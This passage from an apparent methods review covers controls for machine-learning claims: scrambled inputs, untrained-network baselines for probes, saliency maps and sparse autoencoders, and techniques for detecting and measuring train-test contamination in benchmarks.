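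Researchers face the same problem when they delete pixels to find out which parts of an image matter. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed also deleting the pixels from the training images and retraining the model. It tested the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. When the uninformative inputs were removed first, the retrained model's accuracy held steady until 75% of the inputs were gone and only informative ones were left to remove.

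*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that retraining produces a different model, which may rely on different information than the original did. Retraining is therefore better suited to questions about the benchmark than to questions about a particular model. The new model can also learn from the shape of the deleted area, as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes. For example, if a researcher blacks out every tumour, the outline of the black patch still shows that a tumour was there.

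Most researchers can't retrain a frontier model, so they often compare scrambling with a gentler change, such as paraphrasing. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different language models represent the same sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences for one of the two models lowered the similarity from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling lowered it to 0.22. Not every change in wording therefore has the same effect as scrambling. The larger drop could still occur because scrambled sentences are unfamiliar to the model, since a paraphrase is still an ordinary sentence.

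### Scrambling the training text

In the main experiment of the pre-training study, Sinha and colleagues shuffled the words within every sentence of a large collection of books and Wikipedia articles, pre-trained RoBERTa on the result, and then gave it normal text for each task. On average it scored only 3.3 points below a model pre-trained on normal text. A model pre-trained on words drawn at random by frequency, without information about which words occur together, was 18 points worse. They concluded that pre-training helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together.

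The scrambled model still missed some grammar. In one set of test sentences, it chose correctly between singular and plural verbs 59.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the normal model.

In *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied that the scrambling had left traces of the original word order. Language models split many words into pieces. The earlier study had shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, and the model could learn from them which positions are adjacent. To check, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a probe on the models' activations to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. With 10,000 training examples, the probe was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the one trained on scrambled text, and 50.2% for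 a model without any information about position.

Some information survived even when they shuffled after splitting, because certain words, such as "thank", are more common in short sentences. They also tried harder tasks, such as deciding who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The scrambled model was an average of 8.1 points behind on a group of tasks that depend more on context, compared with 1.75 on two others. The original result holds for many popular benchmarks, but it doesn't show that language models can do without word order in general.

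Even a thorough shuffle may not remove the information if a model can work out the original order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) used a language model to put scrambled sentences back in order and recovered most of the lost performance on a set of standard tasks. In *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023), GPT-4 undid about 96% of the damage when the letters of every word were scrambled, while the open model Falcon-180b undid 13%. How well a scramble works as a control can therefore depend on the model. However, *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) found that language models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to restore its original order.

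### Choosing what to destroy

A script can choose some of these controls without any information about a paper's claims. If the inputs come in separate fields, it can drop each field in turn. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) does this with four fixed prompts, which give the model the image and the question, only one of them, or neither. The answer options stay the same. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a Polish benchmark, includes runs without the image and runs without the question in its standard evaluation.

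A script can also shuffle words, but it should do so after the text is split into its final units and use a new random order for each sentence. The pre-training study originally used one seed throughout, so it rearranged all sentences of the same length in the same way, which a model might learn to reverse. Varying the seeds made little difference in that case (82.6% and 82.9% on MultiNLI). The strength of the shuffle matters more. In *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025), moving 5% of the text units by up to five places lowered accuracy by only 0.6%. A shuffle this small is too mild to test whether a model needs word order.

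For more specific claims, someone has to read the claim to choose the right control. If the claim is that a model diagnoses cancer from the tumour in a scan, the control covers the tumour and leaves the rest of the scan visible, and a second run should cover an equally large area elsewhere. If the claim is that a model understands who did what to whom, swapping the two names is a better test than shuffling the whole sentence, because the result is still ordinary English and the right answer changes.

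Someone also has to decide whether the remaining score is a problem. One of the hypotheses in the datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a model could know to be true without any premise. *VMMU* attributes much of models' performance without the visual material to subject knowledge and to ruling out implausible options, as a student would in an exam. That is a serious objection to a claim that the model can read the diagrams, but not to a claim that it can pass the exam.

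## Untrained networks as a comparison for claims about representations

Researchers can repeat the analysis on a network with the same architecture but random weights, then compare the results. If they find as much grammatical information in the random network as in the trained one, for example, the finding is not evidence that the information came from training.

Untrained networks can give surprisingly good results because random layers mix their input without destroying most of it. In a random language model, the word "the" still produces similar activations wherever it occurs. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on those activations, can learn to label this pattern as an article even though the network has learned no grammar.

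Pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network uses can mislead in a similar way. Many image networks compare each pixel with its neighbours, so even with random weights they respond in the same way across a plain area and differently at an edge. The picture for such a network may therefore trace the outline of a bird and seem to explain the answer "bird".

### Ways to randomise a network

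Full re-initialisation replaces every weight with a new random draw. This removes everything the network learned, but it can also change the typical size of the weights, and so of the activations. To keep the overall scale while destroying the learned arrangement, researchers can shuffle the trained weights within each layer or draw new ones with the same mean and variance.

Randomising a network layer by layer helps to show which layers an effect depends on. Researchers either randomise only one layer, or start at the output and randomise each layer in turn until no learned weights remain. In language models, they sometimes keep the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent pieces of text, and randomise everything above them. Because the embeddings are still trained, that comparison measures only what the later layers add.

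A comparison with untrained networks usually needs more than one random network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) found that the size of geometric structures in the activations of small networks varied strongly between random seeds. For one architecture, five of the 12 structures from untrained networks were larger than their trained counterparts.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours each pixel by how much it matters to a model's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if the pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation discards negative values during this calculation, which gives cleaner pictures.

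In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what the model has learned. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps, starting at the output layer. Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, a coarser method based on the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, stayed the same even when no learned weights were left. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image filter that uses no model.

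The other test compared a network trained on real labels with one trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them. Gradient and GradCAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit for the network trained on shuffled labels.

In maps made by multiplying the gradient by the image, the bird remained visible after several steps of randomisation because the image itself is part of the product. But Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the original and randomised maps dropped to zero almost at once if they kept the signs, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the answer. The correlation stayed well above zero if they ignored the signs.

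Later work showed that the design of the test can also determine which methods pass. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a good map might highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They built tasks in which the correct map is known. In one, each image showed two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on this task, since they highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

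Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. First, it rewards maps that change when the network is randomised, which favours noisy maps. They proved that a map of pure noise gets a near-perfect score on the test when change is judged by a common measure of image similarity. Second, randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. The test penalises the map for this lack of change.

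They also compared the results with occlusion tests, which blur parts of an image and check whether the model's output changes as the map predicts. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods on these tests, although it ranked below them under randomisation.

*Sanity Checks Revisited*, by Hedström, Weber and colleagues, proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops. The first averages each map over many slightly altered copies of the image to reduce noise. The second randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, so it needs no measure of similarity between maps. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021) found that maps were more sensitive to randomisation on text than on images.

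The original principle still holds despite these objections, because a map that doesn't depend on the model can't help anyone debug it. But failure on one dataset is weak grounds for rejecting a method, and the scores are a poor way to rank methods that pass.

### Control tasks for probes

A probe's accuracy depends on both the network and the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated the two by giving the probe a second task with random answers. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. This differs from an ordinary label shuffle, which would give each occurrence its own tag and leave nothing to learn. Here a probe can succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They defined

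selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe had a selectivity of 97.2 − 71.2 = 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was hardly more accurate on the real task but memorised far more, so its selectivity was 97.3 − 92.8 = 4.5 points. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

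Hewitt and Liang also used an untrained comparison, a random layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. Their linear probe results show why accuracy alone can mislead.

| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe predicted parts of speech only 0.3 points more accurately from ELMo's second layer than from the random layer, but it was much worse at recognising individual words from the second layer. Its part-of-speech predictions from that layer must therefore have relied more on something other than word identity, so the small gap doesn't show that the layer had learned nothing about parts of speech.

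Selectivity can mislead, because a probe can score well on random tags without learning much itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt to get the tags from the language model, instead of training a separate classifier. This method scored 74.48% on random tags, so its selectivity was low, although the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. It probably scored well because the random tags depend on word identity, which the model encodes.

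*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. Researchers now adapt these tasks to test for the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

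### Random baselines for sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels for a concept that the researcher has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder looks for candidate concepts by itself. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ, with nearly all the z's equal to zero.

Each direction is a candidate feature. Because there may be tens of thousands of them, researchers often have a language model describe the texts that activate a feature. A model then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active, and the accuracy of these predictions serves as an interpretability score.

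In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with two versions whose weights were randomised. Both randomised versions kept each weight matrix's mean and variance, and one also kept the learned embeddings. The interpretability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in small models.

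Heap and colleagues also included a negative control in which a word received a new random vector each time it occurred. This control scored close to chance, so the scoring can detect a complete lack of structure. The random networks scored well because the same word still produced consistent activations, and a feature that means "this word is present" is easy to describe.

A different measure did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. Features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in the random networks still responded to only one or a few. This is indirect evidence of abstraction, but it shows that the trained and random networks scored similarly on interpretability partly because of limitations in the score.

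*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Its main baseline started with random directions and let each one move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

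This baseline can still learn a good deal under the limit of 0.8, because a direction that stays within it can reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature that it was unrelated to at the start (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the share of variation that the autoencoder could rebuild fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Concept detection didn't get worse, and both versions scored 0.70 at one setting. It is therefore the least informative of these measures, probably because some of 73,728 random directions will match almost any concept by luck.

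The positive control run by Korznikov and colleagues raises more concern about sparse autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

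Some analyses pass the comparison. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual dimensions of language models for 175 features. None reached the paper's threshold in untrained copies of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. The paper tested only one randomly initialized copy of each model, so the variation between copies is unknown.

### The dead-salmon argument

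In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent responses in its brain because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for explaining neural networks should also be tested on systems known to contain nothing relevant. It calculates p-values with the formula used in shuffled-label tests, but with random networks instead of shuffled labels.

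The paper tried this comparison on three kinds of published probing result, with 100 random networks for each. When predicting the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the language model BERT did clearly better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random versions. A random network still preserves which words a review contains, and words like "awful" presumably reveal much about its sentiment. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions.

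The third result concerned whether a language model contains a map of the world. A probe predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. Using the embeddings alone, it explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates, and it still explained 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. It did significantly better with the trained model's last layers. So the later layers add geographical information, but much of the apparent map was already in the embeddings of the place names.

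A result that beats every random network can still have several incompatible explanations. In the paper's example, a network copies its input to two units, A and B, and switches its output on if either is on. A circuit with only A or only B reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. Forcing each unit on separately would settle which explanation is right, because the output responds to both units, but testing more random networks would not.

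### Interpreting a tie

If a trained and an untrained network score the same, the chosen measure gives no evidence that training contributed. The trained network may still have the information and use it. For example, much of the information about parts of speech is in the words themselves, so both networks have it. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with recordings of brain activity, uses random networks to measure what training adds beyond the architecture, tokenization and the fitted readout.

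The measure may also be too coarse. *The Standardization Trap* (2026) tested whether models for tabular data process labels jointly, using a quantity that should be above zero if they do. It was also above zero in random networks, so a yes-or-no test couldn't distinguish them from trained models. A graded version could, giving at least 29.5% for every query to a trained model and at most 3.4% for the random copies.

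When an untrained network does as well as a trained one, how much that matters depends on the claim. *PISCES* (2026) describes a system that looks for anomalies in the solar wind as a warning of space weather. In one comparison, ten of 11 trained runs scored below the average of the untrained ones, though two other comparisons favoured the trained weights. The trained and untrained versions used the same normalisation, scoring formula and alarm threshold, which evidently accounted for much of the performance. That is a serious problem for a claim about what the network learned, but the system as a whole could still be useful.

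A tie between one trained model and its random version does not imply a tie for other models. Among the existing EEG models that Zare tested, BIOT tied with its random version at recognising Alzheimer's disease, but REVE scored 0.767 against 0.574 for random weights on the harder task of distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia.

### What a script can do

Randomising a network requires no training, and a script can do it for any model whose weights are available. *The Standardization Trap* calls every module's built-in reset function, then draws new values for any weights those functions miss. A script should also reset the averages that some networks store during training, which are easy to overlook. It should then confirm that nothing learned is left, as Zare did by checking that every audited part of the encoder differed from the trained version.

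The computing time goes into repeating the analysis on each random network. Probes take little compute, and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. But each sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 20 random networks would need about 240 hours for a single layer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests comparisons that need less compute, such as randomising one block.

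A script can apply a threshold, but someone still has to choose a comparison that could plausibly produce the same result. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and found that every concept scored far higher than a version shuffled across space and time. That test was too easy, because shuffling destroys smoothness and even a random network computes smooth functions. The paper instead compared each network with five untrained ones and with others trained on different equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of their scores.

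## Scanning for overlap between training and test data

Shuffled-label tests usually miss near-duplicates, which are test items that also appear in the training data in slightly changed form. Researchers can find them by comparing the training and test sets directly. Methods that can detect more heavily altered copies generally need more computation and more checking by hand.

### Exact copies and shared word sequences

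A hash function turns a text or an image file into a short number. Identical items always get the same number, and different items almost never do. A script can hash every training item, store the results and look up each test item, in time that grows only with the total number of items. But changing one character or pixel gives an unrelated number. Scripts for text usually standardise capitals, spaces and punctuation before hashing, but this only helps with trivial changes.

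Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found no exact copies of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images in its training set, but they did find 286 duplicates with small differences, such as a shift in colour or position, which a scan for exact copies would miss. Exact copies do occur elsewhere. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. One dataset contained at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, although the developers had filtered for test items. The developers have since fixed the error.

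An n-gram scan looks for runs of n consecutive words that occur in both the training and test sets. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. An index of all the runs in the test set lets a script check the training data in one pass, which is faster than comparing every pair of items. The scan can find a test question copied into the middle of a long web page, which a hash of the whole page would miss.

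Rewording a test question can hide it from an n-gram scan. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model rephrase test questions until the scan no longer flagged them. For example, "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". They compared several detection methods on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each comparison used 100 pairs of a question and its copy, and 100 unrelated pairs. The F1 scores below are for American history. F1 combines the share of copies found with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

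| Method | Identical copies | Rephrased in English | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 10 words | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embeddings, then a language model judge | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

The 0.816 for identical copies is due to false alarms. If the scan found all 100 copies, this score means it also flagged 45 of the 100 unrelated pairs. Exam questions often share stock phrases, and two different algebra questions can have the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). Shared sources also cause false alarms. The reading test SQuAD takes its passages from Wikipedia, so a model trained on Wikipedia has seen the passages but not necessarily the questions.

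### MinHash with banding

MinHash finds pairs of items that share much of their text, without comparing every pair. It measures overlap by the Jaccard similarity s, the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. The elements are usually short word sequences, and their length affects s. The two sentences about Janet's ducks share five of nine distinct words (s = 0.56) but no three-word sequences (s = 0).

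1. Turn each item into a set of short word sequences.
2. Apply a random hash function to every sequence in the set and keep the smallest value.
3. Repeat with other hash functions until each item has, say, 100 smallest values.
4. Divide these into b = 20 bands of r = 5 values.
5. Treat two items as candidates if they agree on all five values in at least one band, then compare the candidates in full.

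Two items agree on one hash with probability s. Each sequence in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the items agree exactly when that sequence belongs to both. They therefore agree on a whole band with probability sʳ, miss all b bands with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ, and become candidates with probability

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With b = 20 bands of r = 5 values each, the probability that two items with similarity s share at least one band is 99.96% at s = 0.8, 80% at s = 0.6, 19% at s = 0.4 and 0.6% at s = 0.2. Adding values to each band reduces false candidates, and adding bands reduces misses. Computing the smallest hash values takes one pass through the data, and only items that share a band need a full comparison.

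MinHash works well for documents of similar length. But if a web page with 5,000 distinct sequences contains all 50 sequences of a test question, their Jaccard similarity is only 0.01, and the pair will almost never become a candidate match. Researchers can split long pages into pieces, or measure what share of the question's sequences occurs on the page. Neither method helps detect a thorough paraphrase of the question.

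### Embeddings and language model judges

A neural network can also compute an embedding for a whole text or image, and items with similar content tend to have similar embeddings. A script embeds both datasets, finds the closest training items for each test item, and flags pairs above a similarity threshold. This takes far more computation than counting words. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 graphics processors to process 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data.

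No single similarity threshold works for all data. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 might suit abstract algebra but would miss rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) reports that one definition of a near-duplicate produced almost 14 million matches between a collection of 80 million small images and 10,000 test images. The paper's own rule combined pixel differences with measures of visual similarity and removed 24,000 images for CIFAR-10.

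Two items can also have close embeddings just because they are of the same kind. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, compared medical test images with 1.85 million figures from research papers. One embedding model flagged 19.8% of the images in the SLAKE benchmark, and a stricter one flagged 4.2%. The researchers inspected the images flagged by the stricter model and found that the matches showed the same view of different patients, with at most one possible duplicate.

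A language model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues proposed using an embedding search to retrieve the k training items closest to each test item, then having a model such as GPT-4 judge whether each pair is the same question. The method needs k model calls per test item, regardless of the training set's size. However, its high scores in the table come from an easy test in which the pairs that weren't copies were random. A real scan is harder because the model judges only pairs that the search has already found to be similar.

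Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge on 190 such pairs. It recognised at least 96% of equivalent tasks and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of non-duplicates, but missed up to 30.4% of pairs in which one task was part of the other. At a 5.5% false-alarm rate, a judge that examined 100 non-duplicates would almost certainly flag at least one if its errors were independent, so a stronger model re-examined the flagged pairs.

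### How much overlap scans have found

Barz and Denzler used embeddings to find the closest training image for each CIFAR test image, then inspected the pairs by eye. They found that 3.25% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had a duplicate in the training set or elsewhere in the test set.

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three datasets of factual questions. Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had answers that also appeared in the training data. Many different questions can have the answer "India", so this overlap isn't necessarily a flaw. But in samples of 1,000 questions from each test set, between 28% and 34% were paraphrases of a training question with the same answer, even though the datasets contained no exact duplicate questions.

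Yang and colleagues found rephrased versions of 18.9% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, in a small sample of a public code collection. They also found rephrased versions of 12.8% of the problems in CodeAlpaca, a training set generated by an OpenAI model. Developers can therefore introduce test items through synthetic data without copying the benchmark.

The search of Olmo 3's data found even more overlap. Spiesberger and colleagues counted a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. By this definition, every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the harder problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and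 0.57% for MBPP. The definition is broad, and one of the MBPP problems is to flatten a nested list, which any large code collection is likely to cover. The 100% rate for MBPP therefore reflects how basic the exercises are as much as it reflects contamination.

### Measuring inflation

Finding overlap doesn't show how much it raised the score. A model might have learned nothing from a test example in its training data, or might have solved it anyway. In *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), removing near-duplicates from the test sets of several image tasks barely changed the results. By contrast, Yang and colleagues raised a Llama 2 model's MMLU score from 54.8% to 85.9% by training it on rephrased test questions. The training went through the rephrased test 16 times, so this result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of accidental overlap.

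Spiesberger and colleagues tested a more realistic amount of overlap by mixing 500 semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 problems from the reasoning benchmark MuSR, into 10,000 training examples. After ten passes over the data, Olmo 3 scored 16.9 percentage points higher on those problems than the same model trained without duplicates. It also scored 11.4 points higher on 125 other problems that had no duplicates, partly because the comparison model's score on them had fallen during training. Two Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points on these other problems.

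A common remedy is to remove the overlapping test items and score the model on the rest. On CIFAR-100, for example, ResNet-110 got 26.1% of the test images wrong, but only 2.9% of the 891 that had a duplicate in the training set. Without those images, its error rate would be about 28.3%. Barz and Denzler instead replaced all the duplicates with new images, and the error rate rose to 29.2%.

The further rise suggests that the new images were harder. The published figures imply that the network got at least 35% of them wrong, compared with 28.3% of the original images that had no training duplicate. On CIFAR-10, the figures are at least 16% and 5.4%. So most of the increase on CIFAR-10 came from harder replacement images rather than the loss of memorised answers, even though Barz and Denzler had tried to choose comparable images.

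Clean test items, those that don't overlap with the training data, can be harder than the other items in the same test set. In the study by Lewis and colleagues, one large language model correctly answered 77.2% of the Natural Questions items that repeated a training question, but only 9.4% of those whose answer never occurred in training. Memorisation surely explains much of this gap. But common answers, such as countries and famous people, are more likely to occur in the training data, so the clean items have rarer answers and are probably harder.

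Comparing scores on copied and clean test items can also miss inflation. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the copied half and to 87.3% on the other half. Someone who compared the halves would find a difference of 0.6 points and might conclude that the copies hardly mattered. The gain on the other half is real skill at MuSR problems but may not extend to reasoning in general, so whether it counts as inflation depends on which of the two the score is meant to measure.

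To correct for difficulty, researchers can compare the model with one that hasn't seen the test. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use paraphrased questions as the clean set and calculate

inflation = (original − paraphrase) for the tested model − (original − paraphrase) for the clean model.

The second term matters because paraphrasing can make questions harder. On HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a text, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the paraphrases. After the correction, average inflation was 18.7 points for models deliberately trained on the test questions and −1.2 for two models trained only on legitimate training data. The method did not detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but a comparison with newly written questions did.

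Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models, once by their scores on the original questions and once by their scores on the paraphrases, and no model moved more than three places. Removing the duplicates also left the rankings of the CIFAR networks nearly unchanged. Overlap seems less harmful to comparisons between models than to claims about how well a model performs, unless one model's training data contains much more of the test set than the others' does.

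### Tests for models with closed training data

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in a model's behaviour. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model gives to a benchmark's questions in their published order with the probability it gives them in shuffled orders. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file shouldn't tend to give it a higher probability than the others. The test requires access to these probabilities but not to the model's weights.

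1. Divide the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring questions, for example 50.
2. Compute the log probability of each block in the published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within each block many times and average the log probabilities.
4. Subtract the average from the published order's value, and use a t-test to check whether the mean difference across blocks is above zero.

As a positive control, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets. The test detected all seven sets that occurred at least ten times, but none of the three that occurred once (p = 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48). In further runs, the fewest copies it could detect was about four. The test also can't detect contamination if a developer shuffled the questions before training, or if the training data contains paraphrases scattered across the web.

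Order-based contamination tests give false alarms when a benchmark's published order isn't arbitrary. Two studies discovered this only by using negative controls, which are models that shouldn't have seen the benchmark. Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 files because the test flagged them for such models, including one trained only on medical papers. Xu and colleagues got a p-value of 0.002 for one model on PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, but they also got 0.0016 for BLIP-2, an older model without medical training. PathVQA groups questions by source slide, which probably makes its order easier to predict.

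The option-shuffling test, from *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* by Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), checks each question separately. A question with four answer options can be written in 24 orders, and the test flags it as leaked if the model assigns the highest probability to the published order. If every order were equally likely to rank first, the test would flag 1 in 24 questions (4.2%) by chance.

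The real false-alarm rate can be much higher. Ni and colleagues trained LLaMA2-7B once on 500 MMLU questions and tested it on these and 500 others. The test flagged 62% of the trained questions, and its precision of 76% implies that it also flagged about 20% of the others. False alarms can occur because options often have a natural order, such as rising numbers or "all of the above" at the end. The model may also have seen some of the other questions before, since Llama 2's developers reported heavy contamination in over 10% of MMLU. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) also describes how changing the order of options alters the answers models choose.

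A second version of the test flags a question if any order of its options is unusually probable, since developers may have shuffled them. This version was right about half the time after one round of training, which is no better than chance, and 80% to 85% of the time after ten rounds.

Other methods compare a model's behaviour on a benchmark with its behaviour on similar text that it can't have seen. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tried three recent detection methods on 25 models and got the right outcome in 201 of 335 cases. One common cause of error was a comparison set that differed from the benchmark in ways other than being unseen. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes the useful requirement that someone who sees only the text should be unable to tell which set an item came from. Comparison sets from a later date or another website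 usually fail it.

A negative result may just mean that the test was too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items needed to detect contamination 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

m ≈ (2.486 / (α × e))²

Here α is the share of the benchmark that the model has seen, and e is the difference in the detector's average score between seen and unseen items, in standard deviations. If e is 1, detecting 10% exposure takes about 620 items, and detecting 1% takes about 62,000, over four times the size of MMLU's test set. The formula underestimates the number of items needed when its result is only a few dozen. In a small model, Shihab and colleagues found that exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases and word-shuffled copies left weaker ones, and training on the answers alone left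 no detectable trace.

Benchmark authors can make it easier to detect training on test data by planting markers before release. *DyePack* adds items with randomly chosen target answers to a benchmark, and a model that gives these answers has probably trained on the file. Because the targets are random, benchmark authors can calculate exactly how often a model that hadn't trained on the file would match them by chance. The test requires only the model's answers. The method can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

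### Splitting by group, time or structure

Researchers who build their own dataset can prevent much of the overlap by changing how they split it. They can put all of a patient's records on the same side of the split. For forecasts, they can train on earlier dates and test on later ones. In drug discovery, they can group molecules by chemical similarity and assign each group to one side, so that the model can't score well by memorizing training molecules that closely resemble the test molecules.

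A script can make any of these splits once someone has chosen the grouping, which should depend on how people will use the model. If chemists want predictions for variants of compounds they have already measured, a test on unfamiliar families will underestimate the model's usefulness. With a split by time, a lower score on later items doesn't prove that the model had memorised the earlier ones, because the later items may differ in topic or difficulty.

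## Repeated runs and re-tuned baselines

A new method can beat an older one on clean test data without being better. It may have had a lucky run, or its developers may have tuned it more carefully than the older method. Researchers check for luck by repeating both methods with different random choices, and for unequal effort by tuning the older method, the baseline, as thoroughly as the new one.

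### What a seed fixes

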